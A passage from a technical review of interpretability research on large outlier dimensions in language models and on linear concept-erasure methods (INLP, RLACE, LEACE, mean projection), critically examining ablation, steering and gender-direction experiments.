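The best value was negative in all 27 combinations of model and task, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The benefit over ordinary fine-tuning was small. Scores rose in 21 cases, fell in five and stayed the same in one, using the more lenient of the two question-answering scores. The average gain was about a third of a point, and the largest was 1.2 points. Rudman and Eickhoff tried 24 settings of their method for each combination, which could account for some of the gain.

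The result is better evidence that enforcing evenness is harmful than that outliers are useful. To explain it, Rudman and Eickhoff cite Mickus and colleagues' argument that evenness prevents the clustering a classifier needs. Rudman and Eickhoff's measure also ignores the model's coordinates, so a single stretched direction that mixes hundreds of dimensions would score the same as a single outlier dimension.

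### Larger models

The closest test on larger models removes outlier dimensions instead of reading the answer from them. Zhao, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *On the Analysis and Distillation of Emergent Outlier Properties*, studied Flan-T5, a family of models trained to follow instructions, without fine-tuning them for each task. They defined outlier dimensions by unusually large or small normalisation gains and set those gains to zero throughout the model. The layers then received no input from these dimensions, but the large values still counted in the normaliser's divisor, so zeroing the gains didn't directly inflate the other entries.

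| Model | Change | SST-2 | QNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL (3 billion parameters) | None | 94.7% | 94.2% | 86.3% |
| | 100 ordinary dimensions disabled | 94.7% | 93.8% | 86.3% |
| | 100 outlier dimensions disabled | 67.4% | 50.6% | 49.8% |
| Flan-T5-XXL (11 billion parameters) | None | 95.9% | 92.8% | 89.9% |
| | 100 ordinary dimensions disabled | 95.9% | 93.0% | 89.5% |
| | 100 outlier dimensions disabled | 95.3% | 91.1% | 82.0% |

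The smaller model drops to chance on two quite different tasks, the same broad damage that Kovaleva and colleagues saw in BERT. In the 11-billion-parameter model, disabling 100 outliers barely changes performance on sentiment, so the model can classify a review's sentiment using its other dimensions. Performance on RTE drops more, by 8 points. A rule based on the value of a single disabled dimension might still predict sentiment, but the model evidently doesn't need that dimension to do so.

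## Do some large dimensions respond to a particular subject matter?

The models in the previous section had been fine-tuned on the same question that the single dimension answered. In *Embracing Anisotropy*, Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) make a broader claim about models that were not fine-tuned for the test. They argue that very large dimensions arise because the model specialises, so that one dimension responds to biology terms and another to numbers. This is the strongest recent case for reading large values as concepts. The evidence supports parts of their claim, but mainly for dimensions that are not the largest.

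### Choosing dimensions by size

The experiments use MMLU, a test with four-option questions in 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to world religions. For each subject, Roh and colleagues took 50 questions to find the important dimensions and another 50 to test them. Their main model is Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small open model from Google with 2,304 dimensions. They score dimension *j* by

*sⱼ* = average over layers and questions of | average over tokens of *hⱼ* |.

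The formula averages over tokens before it takes the absolute value, so steady dimensions tend to score higher than ones that vary a lot around zero. The average includes the start token, a marker that opens every prompt. In a prompt of 150 tokens, a dimension that equals 900 at the start token and zero everywhere else scores 6.

Roh and colleagues call the 100 highest-scoring dimensions for a subject its "domain-critical dimensions". For high school biology, the top dimension scores 115.2, the tenth 11.0 and the hundredth 1.9, while the average over all dimensions is 1.2. So the label covers a few extreme outliers and many dimensions that score only somewhat above average.

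### Removing one dimension at a time

To check that a dimension's magnitude matters, Roh and colleagues set each dimension to zero in every layer, one dimension at a time, and measured accuracy on the 50 test questions. They did the same with Qwen-3-8B, a larger model from Alibaba. The table shows average accuracy over the 57 subjects after removing the dimension whose removal lowered accuracy the most in each subject, the second most, and so on.

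| Model | Intact | Most harmful | 2nd | 5th | 10th | 100th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 56.53% | 41.97% | 46.81% | 50.71% | 52.39% | 54.25% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 73.30% | 21.97% | 38.67% | 63.44% | 68.98% | 71.97% |

With 50 questions per subject, each answer is worth two percentage points. Gemma's tenth most harmful dimension therefore accounts for the loss of about two correct answers per subject, and its hundredth for about one. Some of this loss is due to chance, because the ranking selects the worst of 2,304 results using the same questions on which the loss is measured.

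The 100 dimensions selected by the size score include, on average, 89.39% of the ten that do the most harm in a subject when zeroed. A random 100 would include about 4% of them, so size predicts harm very well. But zeroing a larger dimension changes the vector more, so one would expect a high overlap whatever these dimensions encode.

Qwen's 21.97% is below the 25% expected from guessing. Roh and colleagues count an answer as correct only if the output exactly matches the right letter, so any output other than a letter is marked wrong. A model that had lost only its knowledge of biology would still pick one of the four letters. Ranking dimensions by harm favors results that are low by chance, but ranking them by size, which ignores accuracy, shows the same collapse. Removing the second-largest dimension for each subject leaves Qwen at 23.39%, while removing the fifth-largest lowers its accuracy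 by only 0.18 points, so the whole model seems to depend on one or two dimensions.

Gemma-2-2B's performance, like LLaMA2-7B's, seems to depend on the constant part of its massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports that zeroing these activations raised perplexity from 8.05 to 101.73, while fixing them at their averages left it at 8.05.

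### What the dimensions respond to

For each dimension, Roh and colleagues averaged each token's value over all layers and listed the tokens with the highest averages.

| Dimension | Rank in biology | Rank in mathematics | Tokens with the highest values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 334 | 1 | 1 | The start token and "The", then "biology", "Krebs" and "lipids", or "mathematics", "probability" and "triangle" |
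| 1645 | 3 | 3 | "Answer", "questions", "must" |
| 1068 | 4 | 4 | "the", "is", "to" |
| 2106 | 7 | Not in top 10 | "ATP", "phosphorylation", "fatty", "glycerol" |
| 1046 | Not in top 10 | 8 | Digits |

Eight of the ten largest dimensions are the same in both subjects, and the first four are in the same order. Dimensions that look specific to one subject rank lower. In Llama-3.1-8B, Roh and colleagues' example of a mathematics dimension ranks 14th, and their example of a biology dimension ranks 13th. The largest dimensions therefore differ least between subjects, whereas one would expect them to differ most if large values marked subject matter.

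Roh and colleagues interpret dimension 334 as a marker of the domain and topic. Its value at the start token is 2,044 in every prompt. The first token can attend only to itself, so this value can't contain anything about biology. The word "biology" also has the same value, 147.3, in every biology prompt, because these prompts all open with the same sentence naming the subject and later tokens can't affect it. Finding the word at the top of many prompts therefore counts as only one observation.

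At other tokens, dimension 334 is mostly a constant. Its score of 115.2 for biology implies a value of roughly 100 at an ordinary token, if prompts are about 150 tokens long and the sign stays the same across layers. In a question about lipids, the value is 148 at "lipids", 121 at "the", 118 at "questions" and 116 at a question mark. The variation above the constant seems to be larger at topic words, but it is small compared with the constant, and zeroing the dimension removes both.

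Dimension 1046 is odd in a different way. The size score ignores sign, but the token lists rank signed values. In a question about the area of a triangle, the dimension's "highest" tokens are mostly digits, with values between 0.4 and −6.3. Its average must be well below that for it to rank eighth in mathematics, so it is closest to zero on the digits. It may still separate numbers from words quite well, but it would do so by being small on numbers and large otherwise, the reverse of a detector that activates strongly on mathematics.

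Dimension 2106 is the best candidate for encoding a concept. Its highest values in a question about respiration are mostly at terms such as "ATP", and in a question about lipids they shift to "acids", "glycerol" and "fatty". When Roh and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, label the tokens at the dimension's 100 highest values across a set of biology prompts, it classed 73% as biology. For dimension 334 the figure was 84%, and in mathematics prompts 53% of that dimension's top tokens were mathematical.

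These percentages need a baseline, the share of *all* tokens in the prompts that GPT-4o-mini would label as biology, which the appendices don't give. If that share were 10%, biology words would be seven times as common among dimension 2106's top tokens as in the prompts overall; if it were 40%, they would be less than twice as common. The labelling instructions also raise the figure, because the labeller must prefer the subject's own category whenever a token is relevant, even if the token is only a fragment of a word. In mathematics prompts, most of the same dimension's top tokens are general words (54%), but this is weak evidence about selectivity because mathematics questions contain few biology words.

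Looking at top examples from one kind of text has misled researchers before. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) listed the ten sentences with the highest value in each of 25 randomly chosen dimensions of BERT's last layer, using four collections of text. For dimension 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with a date, and those from novels described people taking objects out of pockets and bags. The dimensions averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the lists, close to the 82% for lists made from random directions and far above the 14% for random sets of sentences.

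In Gemma, too, the same large dimension seems to respond to different things in different subjects. In biology and mathematics prompts, dimension 1807 has its highest values at "Answer", "questions" and line breaks. In computer science prompts, it has high values at brackets and variable names, and Roh and colleagues describe it as specialised in programming. Dimension 987 is extreme more often in mathematics than in biology, but in chemistry it appears to detect substances such as iodine. Each dimension may respond to something broader that takes a different form in each subject. Running the same token counts on ordinary-sized dimensions and on random directions would show whether these patterns are related to a dimension's size.

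### Is the harm specific to the subject?

A biology dimension should matter more for biology than for mathematics. Roh and colleagues come close to testing this in their appendices. They removed a dimension with a given size rank for the subject under test, then removed the dimension with the same rank for another subject chosen at random.

| Size rank | Accuracy lost, subject's own dimension | Accuracy lost, another subject's dimension |
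|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.37 points | 1.89 points |
| 10 | 3.37 points | 1.75 points |
| 15 | 1.16 points | 0.74 points |
| 20 | 1.09 points | 0.21 points |

The gap at rank 5 is about 42 answers out of 2,850, which is probably too large to be due to chance. It is the paper's best evidence that some large dimensions matter more for some subjects than for others, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that all large dimensions are interchangeable constants.

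Size could still explain part of the gap, because the method picks a subject's own dimensions for being large on that subject's prompts. If a dimension averages −11 in biology and −4 in mathematics, zeroing it moves the vector almost three times as far in biology. One could remove this difference by fixing dimension 2106 at its average for each subject, then check whether performance still drops more on biology than on mathematics. Roh and colleagues did not run that test, or the simpler one of masking dimension 2106 and comparing the two subjects directly.

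They do report how much three of the dimensions vary in each subject. Dimension 2106 has a variance of 80 in biology, 56 in computer science and 34 in mathematics. Dimension 1046 has a variance of 92 in mathematics and 60 in biology. Each varies most in the subject it is associated with, but a dimension devoted to biology should hardly vary during mathematics questions, and 2106 does. The variances fit a stronger response to certain subjects better than a response to only one.

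### Steering the large dimensions

If the large dimensions hold knowledge about a subject, changing them might improve the model's answers. For each subject, Roh and colleagues computed a mean-difference vector *v* from the questions that the model got wrong to those it got right. They steered with it at strength *α*, either in all dimensions or only in the *k* largest:

*h* ← *h* + *α*(*m* ⊙ *v*),

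where *m* is 1 for the chosen dimensions and 0 for the rest. Steering only the large dimensions raised Gemma's accuracy by an average of 3.09 points, compared with 1.51 for steering all of them. It did better in 34 of the 57 subjects, worse in five and equally well in 18.

The difference of 1.58 points is less than one answer per subject. For both figures, Roh and colleagues chose the best setting for each subject using the same 50 questions they report results on. They had ten settings to choose from when steering all dimensions, one for each strength, but 50 when steering the large ones, because they also tried five values of *k*.

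Making more attempts raises the best score even if none of them works. Suppose steering only shifts scores at random, with a standard deviation of two points (one answer). The best of ten independent attempts would then show an average gain of 3.1 points, and the best of 50 a gain of 4.5. Real settings resemble one another, so the chance gains would be smaller, but the method with more attempts would still have an advantage.

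The appendices allow a fairer comparison by keeping *k* fixed, which gives both methods ten settings.

| Dimensions steered | Average gain | Subjects better / worse / equal, compared with steering all |
|---|---|---|
| 100 largest | 1.47 | 20 / 16 / 21 |
| 200 largest | 1.61 | 23 / 17 / 17 |
| 300 largest | 1.86 | 19 / 12 / 26 |
| 400 largest | 1.86 | 18 / 14 / 25 |
| 500 largest | 2.07 | 21 / 11 / 25 |
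| All 2,304 | 1.51 | – |

Steering only the 100 dimensions that the paper defines as critical produces no more gain than steering all dimensions. The gain rises with *k*, the number of dimensions steered, but the 500th dimension scores 1.19 in biology, almost exactly the model's average, so the extra gain comes from adding dimensions of ordinary size. Selective steering had a similar advantage in four other models, between 0.95 and 1.93 points, when Roh and colleagues tuned the settings for each subject.

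The steering vector is also a poor test of subject matter. It points from wrong answers to right ones within a subject, so it may capture how easy a question is or how confident the model is, rather than biology. This experiment has no control with randomly chosen dimensions. In a separate experiment on refusals, changing the large dimensions affected the model's behaviour far more than changing the same number of random ones, though the random ones probably received smaller changes.

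*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) comes closer to showing that a model uses particular coordinates for a particular property, in this case language. It selects coordinates by how much their values differ, not by how large they are. One version of the method averages the last-layer vectors of 50 sentences in the target language, does the same for their English translations, and takes the 400 coordinates where the averages differ most. The researchers then asked models to translate an English sentence into "a target language", without naming one, and overwrote those 400 coordinates in a single layer with scaled target-language averages. This could switch the output to the chosen language while keeping much of the meaning, and on Llama2-7B it did so better than two earlier methods based on individual feed-forward neurons.

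The intervention changed the language but not the content, which is a more specific effect than the Gemma experiments show. It took hundreds of coordinates, about a tenth of the vector, and they were not exclusive to one language. French and Japanese shared 88 of their 400 coordinates, while two random sets of that size would share about 39. Some of the coordinates may be outliers, because a raw difference in averages tends to be larger where values are larger. But the method doesn't depend on their being outliers, and the result gives no reason to expect the single largest dimension to encode a language.

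### Twelve dimensions and arithmetic

He, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Less is MoE*, report a loss of ability that looks even more selective. They studied Qwen1.5-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model whose feed-forward layers each consist of many small networks, only a few of which are used for each token. The dimensions they examined are the intermediate values inside these networks, between the first and second matrix multiplications, not coordinates of the residual stream.

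He et al. ranked about 1.35 million intermediate dimensions by how strongly each dimension's weights affect the model's error on arithmetic word problems, then set the top 12 dimensions to zero.

| Test | Intact | 12 dimensions zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 35.9% | 0.8% |
| MATH (harder mathematics problems) | 13.0% | 1.1% |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 32.6% | 4.3% |
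| MBPP (writing code) | 24.6% | 17.0% |
| Three multiple-choice knowledge tests, average | 59.8% | 56.7% |

The twelve are activation outliers, with average sizes between 7 and 450 times the median. The ranking method partly explains this. The error's sensitivity to an output weight is proportional to the activation the weight multiplies, so large activations get high scores almost automatically.

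He and colleagues attribute the fall in arithmetic scores to a loss of coherent output, which is a better explanation than that these twelve outliers store arithmetic. Zeroing the outliers cut attention to the start token by about 70% in the middle layers, where that token normally acts as an attention sink. The model then often repeated its prompt or wrote garbled text. Arithmetic problems and programming require long, coherent output, while a multiple-choice test requires only a single letter. The fall in coding scores supports this explanation, since code has little in common with word problems except that both take many tokens to write. The remaining 0.8% score on GSM8K came from digits that happened to match.

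A multiple-choice version of the arithmetic problems would help separate the two explanations. If the damaged model could still pick the right answer from four options, the twelve dimensions would be needed for writing out a solution, not for arithmetic itself. But the intact model might also do badly without step-by-step working.

### Predicting the subject from extreme values alone

*Activation magnitudes matter on their own*, a 2025 forum post by Matt Levinson, examines how much one can learn from large values without knowing which dimensions they are in. Levinson used sentences about ten subjects, written in twelve styles such as Japanese or capital letters. For each layer of six small models, he estimated the distribution of activation sizes for every combination of subject and style, then assigned each new sentence to the combination that best matched its values.

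Subjects were hard to predict, with many F1 scores between 0.2 and 0.35. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and equals 1 for perfect prediction. Guessing among ten subjects would give about 0.1. Japanese was easy to recognise, and Spanish and capital letters were moderately easy. When Levinson used only the values in the extreme tails, average F1 rose in four of the models, by 0.03 for subjects and 0.06 for styles, but the method failed almost completely in the two smallest Pythia models.

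In some models, the extreme values contain a weak signal about the subject. Since the method discards the position of each value, it can't show that any particular dimension responds to a subject. Differences between the groups in common words, punctuation or sentence length could also change how often extreme values occur, and Japanese and English sentences differ in all three. The comparison between tails and full vectors isn't quite even either, because Levinson averaged the evidence over values in one case and summed it in the other.

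## When a concept is projected out, does the large direction or the cleanly separating one matter?

Rudman, Roh and their colleagues started from large dimensions and asked what they encode. Another approach is to start from a concept, find a direction in the activations that carries it, and remove that direction to see whether the model still uses the concept. The result depends on the method used to find the direction. In Fabien Roger's 2022 experiment on gender in GPT-2, removing a direction that cleanly separates sentences about women from sentences about men barely changed what GPT-2 wrote. Removing a direction found by another method, along which the two groups differ by a larger amount, had a clearer effect.

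### Three ways to find a direction

All three methods need labelled vectors, such as activations for sentences about women and for sentences about men. Each returns a unit vector *v*, the direction to project out.

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar et al., 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the label, then projects out the classifier's weight vector, *v*. After the projection, that classifier gives every vector the same score. A new classifier trained on the projected vectors can often still predict the label, so INLP repeats the two steps until new classifiers do no better than guessing.

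"Null It Out: Guarding Protected Attributes by Iterative Nullspace Projection" applies INLP to GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector, using the 7,500 words most associated with men and the 7,500 most associated with women. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds. The paper concludes that gender takes up dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions.

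**Train the projection against a classifier.** Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, proposed RLACE, which treats the problem as a game:

min(*θ*) max(*P*) Σ ℓ(*yₙ*, *θ* · *Pxₙ*).

Here *xₙ* is a vector, *yₙ* its label, *θ* the classifier's weights, *P* a projection that removes a fixed number of directions, and ℓ the classifier's error. Training alternates between updating *θ* to reduce the error for the current *P* and updating *P* to increase it.

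Removing a single direction from GloVe with RLACE lowered accuracy at predicting gender to about 50%, a level INLP had not reached after removing 20. On BERT's vectors for short biographies, a classifier could predict the person's gender 99.3% of the time. Removing one INLP direction lowered this to 99.0%, while removing one RLACE direction lowered it to 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% from always guessing the more common gender. INLP needed about 100 directions to do the same, and by then accuracy at predicting profession had fallen from 79.1% to 71.9%, compared with 78.9% after RLACE. So the "dozens to hundreds" of gender directions were a product of INLP.

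In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) projected out the mean-difference direction, which needs no training. On GloVe, one such projection lowered accuracy to 50.6%, while INLP took 14 rounds to reach the same level. Mean projection also disturbed the other words less, changing 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 random words, while INLP changed 43.

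Haghighatkhah and colleagues also found that some of INLP's apparent effects are unrelated to gender. After 35 rounds of INLP, the correlation between GloVe's word similarities and human judgements rose from 0.373 to 0.489. But 35 projections along random directions also raised it, to 0.447 on average. So when a method removes many directions, a change in behaviour may come from the number of directions removed rather than from the concept.

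### Gender in GPT-2

Roger changed the activations between layers 23 and 24 of the 48-layer version of GPT-2, whose vectors have 1,600 dimensions. He compared a single INLP direction with a single RLACE direction. The cosine between them was 0.6, so they overlapped only partly.

For each direction, he tried three changes. Projection set the component along the direction to its median. Swapping reflected the component around the median, so that a value 5 above it became 5 below. Doubling moved the component twice as far from the median. To score the effect on GPT-2's output, he took the difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she" and divided it by the larger of the two. A score of 1 means the strongest possible preference for the pronoun that fits the sentence, 0 means no preference, and a negative score means the model prefers the wrong pronoun.

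| Direction | Classifier accuracy after projection | Bias after projection | Bias after swapping | Bias after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 95% | 0.87 | – | – |
| Classifier (one round of INLP) | 90% | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial (RLACE) | about 50% | 0.73 | −0.29 | 0.83 |

The effect also appears in the generated text. Given a prompt about a man called Ezra, the original model referred to him as "he" in all three continuations. It did so in two of three after projection along the adversarial direction, and in none after swapping. Roger tried one other concept, the political left versus the right, and found the same pattern.

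He first drew the opposite conclusion because he had swapped the titles on his plots of the activations along the two directions, which made the influential direction appear to be the one with clean separation. He later corrected the post to say that the classifier finds a clean separation that matters little to the output, while the adversarial method finds a large difference that matters more. He added that this seemed to support the claim he had heard, that large features are probably a sign of crisp concepts.

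It supports only part of that claim. GPT-2 seems to depend more on the direction with the large difference, but that direction separates the concept less cleanly than the other one. Roger writes that the model doesn't seem to rely on the cleanly separating feature it builds.

The adversarial projection also left most of the bias in place. The score was still 0.73, or 84% of the original, even though a linear classifier could no longer read gender from the changed activations. One possible reason is that later layers are nonlinear and can use information a linear classifier misses. On GloVe, a small nonlinear network could still identify gender 81.6% of the time after mean projection. Another possible reason is that removing a difference across a whole dataset doesn't remove it from every part. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that after INLP has hidden gender across all biographies, gender may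 still be readable within the nurses' biographies alone.

### Why the classifier leaves most of the difference behind

Suppose the two classes are equally common and bell-shaped, with averages that differ by a vector *δ*. Let *Σ* be the covariance matrix within each class, which describes how far the vectors spread in each direction. A good classifier direction *w* has a large difference between the averages compared with the spread, so it maximises

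(*w·δ*)² / (*w*ᵀ*Σw*).

The solution is *w* = *Σ*⁻¹*δ*, up to scale. If the coordinates vary independently, the weight of coordinate *i* is *δᵢ*/*σᵢ*², its difference divided by its variance. A coordinate with ten times the standard deviation of another gets a hundredth of the weight for the same difference. The mean-difference direction is *δ*, which is not adjusted for variance.

Suppose two coordinates have variances of 100 and 1, so *Σ* = diag(100, 1), and the class means differ by *δ* = (6, 2). On the large coordinate, the means differ by 6 and the standard deviation is 10, so the classes overlap heavily. On the small one, the means differ by 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the classes separate well. The classifier's weights are (6/100, 2/1) = (0.06, 2), so the weight vector points almost entirely along the small coordinate.

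The best linear accuracy is Φ(½√(*δ*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹*δ*)), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. Here it is Φ(½√(0.36 + 4)) = Φ(1.04), or about 85%. The next table shows what happens when we set the component along one direction to its overall average.

| Direction removed | Best linear accuracy left | Difference between averages left | Typical distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 6.32 | 0 |
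| Classifier, (0.03, 1.00) | 62% | 5.94 (94%) | 1.5 |
| Large coordinate, (1, 0) | 84% | 2.00 (32%) | 10.4 |
| Mean difference, (0.95, 0.32) | 50% | 0 | 10.0 |

Removing the classifier direction leaves 94% of the difference between the averages, so any later layer that reads the large coordinate still receives a strong signal about the class. Removing *δ* leaves nothing for a linear classifier to use, even though the value along *δ* predicts the class only 63% of the time.

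This happens because removing *δ* also disrupts the small, clean coordinate. The only direction left is (−0.32, 0.95), along which the large coordinate contributes a difference of −1.9 and the small one +1.9, so they cancel. The projection also mixes the large coordinate's noise into what remains. Removing *δ* therefore disrupts both signals, so it can't show that the model was using only the large one. Removing the large coordinate alone leaves gender almost as readable as before.

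Ravfogel and colleagues derived the same two directions when ℓ is squared error. The best predictor points along (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*y*, where the rows of *X* are the vectors and *y* holds the labels, but the projection that prevents any linear prediction of the labels removes *X*ᵀ*y*. When there are two classes and the data are centred on zero, *X*ᵀ*y* points along *δ*. RLACE has no such formula for an ordinary classification error, so Roger's adversarial direction may not have been exactly *δ*. If it was close to *δ*, the cosine of 0.6 implies that removing the classifier direction left √(1 − 0.6²) = 80% of the mean difference in GPT-2's activations.

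None of this is specific to language models or outliers. The two directions coincide when the spread is the same in every direction and generally differ when it isn't. Roger noted that GloVe vectors show the same discrepancy.

### What equal averages guarantee

Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that if every class has the same average vector, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected error than one that ignores its input, for any error measure that is convex in the prediction. They also proved the converse, that the averages must be equal if no linear predictor can do better than a constant.

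The first half of the proof uses the fact that, for a convex error, replacing every prediction in a class with the class's average prediction can't raise the expected error. A linear predictor's average prediction for a class is its prediction for the class's average vector. If all classes share that vector, they all get the same average prediction, so a constant predictor does at least as well. One projection is enough for two classes because there is only one difference between averages to remove.

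The guarantee does not cover accuracy, because accuracy isn't a convex error measure. Suppose one class always has the value 0, while the other has −1 in nine cases out of ten and 9 in the tenth. Both average zero, yet a cut-off at −0.5 separates them with 95% accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly points out that a linear score can still tend to rank one group above the other when their averages are equal. Haghighatkhah and colleagues acknowledge that a few extreme points can pull an average away from most of its class. They propose using a multidimensional median instead, but it takes too long to compute for vectors with hundreds of entries.

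Belrose and colleagues also looked for the smallest change that makes the averages equal. For two classes, their formula reduces to

*h* ← *h* − *δ* · (*w·*(*h* − *μ*)) / (*w·δ*),

where *μ* is the overall average and *w* = *Σ*⁻¹*δ* again. The method, also called LEACE, uses the classifier direction to measure how much of the concept a vector contains, then subtracts that amount along the mean-difference direction. In the two-coordinate example it moves a typical vector by 4.4, less than half as far as mean projection, and still leaves linear accuracy at 50%. Most of the large coordinate's variation has nothing to do with the class, and LEACE leaves most of that variation alone.

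The difference matters in real models. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on) from the input to every layer of several models. They compared LEACE with spectral attribute removal, which for two classes is the same as mean projection. The numbers below are the bits the model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better.

| Model | Intact | Random directions removed | LEACE | Spectral attribute removal |
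|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

Spectral attribute removal and LEACE both remove all the part-of-speech information a linear predictor could use, but in LLaMA-7B spectral attribute removal does about two and a half times as much harm. It makes the model predict text worse than a model that uses only token frequencies, which would need 2.90 bits. The extra harm must come from other information the projection removed.

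RLACE also uses an ordinary perpendicular projection, so some of its effect on GPT-2 may have the same cause. Roger changed only one layer, which would limit the harm. Repeating his experiment with LEACE would show how much of the change in pronouns remains when the edit disturbs everything else less.

### Redundancy, damage and borderline cases

In the comments on Roger's post, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda suggested, among other explanations, that a model may represent several features that go together, such as being a woman, wearing a dress and having long hair. Deleting one would then have little effect, because the others carry much of the same information. Roger agreed that something like this was happening, but doubted that his simple sentences had captured most of the related features. Redundancy could help explain why the bias remained at 0.73. It could also explain why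 the two directions differed in effect, since *δ* combines the shifts in all the correlated features, including noisy ones to which a classifier gives little weight.

Nanda also expected the adversarial direction to do more general damage, since breaking a model is easier than editing one concept. Roger agreed that breaking the model was one of the method's main effects. When he ran GPT-2 on a prompt about unicorns with the same random seeds, the adversarial edit changed all three continuations and the classifier edit changed one. The changed continuations were still fluent, and a slight shift in probabilities can change the rest of a text. But in his politics experiments, the model with the gender edit also produced odd results.

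The swap, which Nanda had proposed, is the best evidence that damage isn't the whole explanation. If the model had only lost information about gender, its score should be near zero. Swapping along the adversarial direction brought the score to −0.29, so the model favored the wrong pronoun. Roger judged the text no more broken than after projection. He also noticed that continuations matched the original for longer when the prompt had nothing to do with gender.

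The doubling result suggests that damage also played some part. If the adversarial direction carried only gender, doubling it should have raised the bias score, but the score fell slightly, from 0.87 to 0.83. Roger thought the edit had probably broken too much for the bias to increase.

The two edits may also differ in size. In the worked example, removing *δ* moves a typical vector almost seven times as far as removing the classifier direction. This comparison therefore needs a control too, one that moves GPT-2's activations equally far along an unrelated direction.

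Another commenter objected to using a classifier at all. If one boundary separates two groups almost perfectly, many others usually do too, and a few borderline sentences determine which one training produces. Haghighatkhah and colleagues make much the same argument about the support vector machine, a common type of classifier. When the classes are separable, its direction depends only on points at the edge of each class, however the rest are distributed.

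Roger replied that his classifier labelled nearly all sentences correctly, so it wasn't learning only about unusual ones. He added that the groups always overlapped slightly, so there was no clear gap for borderline points to define. Penalising large weights made no difference, and the original INLP experiments had used support vector machines with very similar results. The covariance argument supports him, because *Σ*⁻¹*δ* depends on the whole distribution, and projecting it out would leave most of the difference between the groups even with unlimited data.

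He did accept the broader point that a classifier finds only correlations. Shauli Ravfogel, who led the work on both INLP and RLACE, said the same of both methods. He added that INLP needs many directions even on the data it was fitted to, so a failure to generalise to new examples can't explain why it needs so many.

### From a large difference to an outlier dimension

In Roger's result, "large" means that the classes are far apart along a direction that combines up to 1,600 coordinates. A single coordinate can be an outlier whether or not the classes differ on it.

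An outlier dimension contributes to the mean difference *δ* only if its average depends on the concept. Suppose the worked example had a third coordinate with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 50 in both classes. Then *δ* would be (6, 2, 0), so mean projection would leave the new coordinate unchanged even though it is by far the largest. Deleting that coordinate would leave gender as readable as before.

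That could be true of gender in GPT-2. Roger observed that activations along the adversarial direction were very large and differed a lot between the classes, but he didn't report how much of the direction's weight fell on outlier dimensions. Repeating the swap with those dimensions fixed at their averages would help settle this. If the pronouns still changed, the effect wouldn't depend on outliers.

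Nanda had asked whether the results were due to dropout, a training technique that randomly zeroes some values, which encourages a model to store information redundantly. Roger repeated the experiment on GPT-Neo-125M, which he believed had been trained without dropout, and found a similar contrast between the two methods. But in this model the adversarial method found an *extremely* large direction, the closest thing to an outlier in these experiments, and removing it harmed the model on all topics.

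This resembles what happened when Kovaleva and colleagues disabled outliers in BERT, and it is not what one would expect from removing gender alone. It would also fit Dettmers's account, in which outliers are used to delete other features. The method may have found the direction because each update to the projection is proportional to the activations, so very large activations can dominate. Computing the mean difference on the same activations would show whether the two groups differed along that direction.

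### Judging directions by what they change

Fabien Roger later tried to find directions by their effect on the output, using neither a classifier nor the class averages. He paired sentences such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is", which differ only in gender. If *h*(A) and *h*(B) are their activations at some layer, he gave sentence B the other sentence's value along *v*:

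*h*(B) ← *h*(B) + ((*h*(A) − *h*(B))·*v*)*v*.

If *v* carries all the gender information the model uses at that layer, the output should now match the output for sentence A. The method, Causal Direction Extraction, adjusts *v* until the two outputs are as similar as possible. Because the new value comes from a real sentence, it is less likely to be extreme than one produced by doubling.

In the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, ordinary classifier directions did badly on this test, almost as badly as the difference between the "she" and "he" rows of the unembedding matrix. RLACE did much better, and the new method did slightly better than RLACE. The new method's direction, found from English sentences such as "She took her", also worked on harder sentences and on French ones. A direction that carried other things besides gender would also get a perfect score on this test, so Roger measured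 the effect on politics and factual statements too. When he removed the directions at layer 7, RLACE's harmed those unrelated tasks slightly more than the new method's did.

He later became less enthusiastic. On ordinary web text with the names and pronouns swapped, Causal Direction Extraction worked much less well, while removing the mean difference still worked reasonably well. The simplest of these directions was therefore more reliable than one fitted to the model's output. But removing the gender direction did not consistently improve results on standard tests of gender bias, so even the better directions did not capture everything those tests measure.

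*Finding features in Transformers*, a 2026 forum post, compares mean-difference directions with directions from sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a large dictionary, and many researchers treat those directions as candidate concepts. The mean-difference directions contrast English with Mandarin, Python with Haskell code, and male with female subjects, using 30 matched prompts per class.

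The researchers rotated an early-layer vector towards each direction while holding its length constant, then measured the change near the end of the model. Small rotations had almost no effect in any direction. In Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B, the mean-difference directions began to have an effect at much smaller angles than the autoencoder directions, most of which did no better than random directions. The same was true in Gemma when they measured the change in output probabilities. In Qwen, a rotation of about 20 degrees towards Mandarin made about 80% of the output Mandarin.

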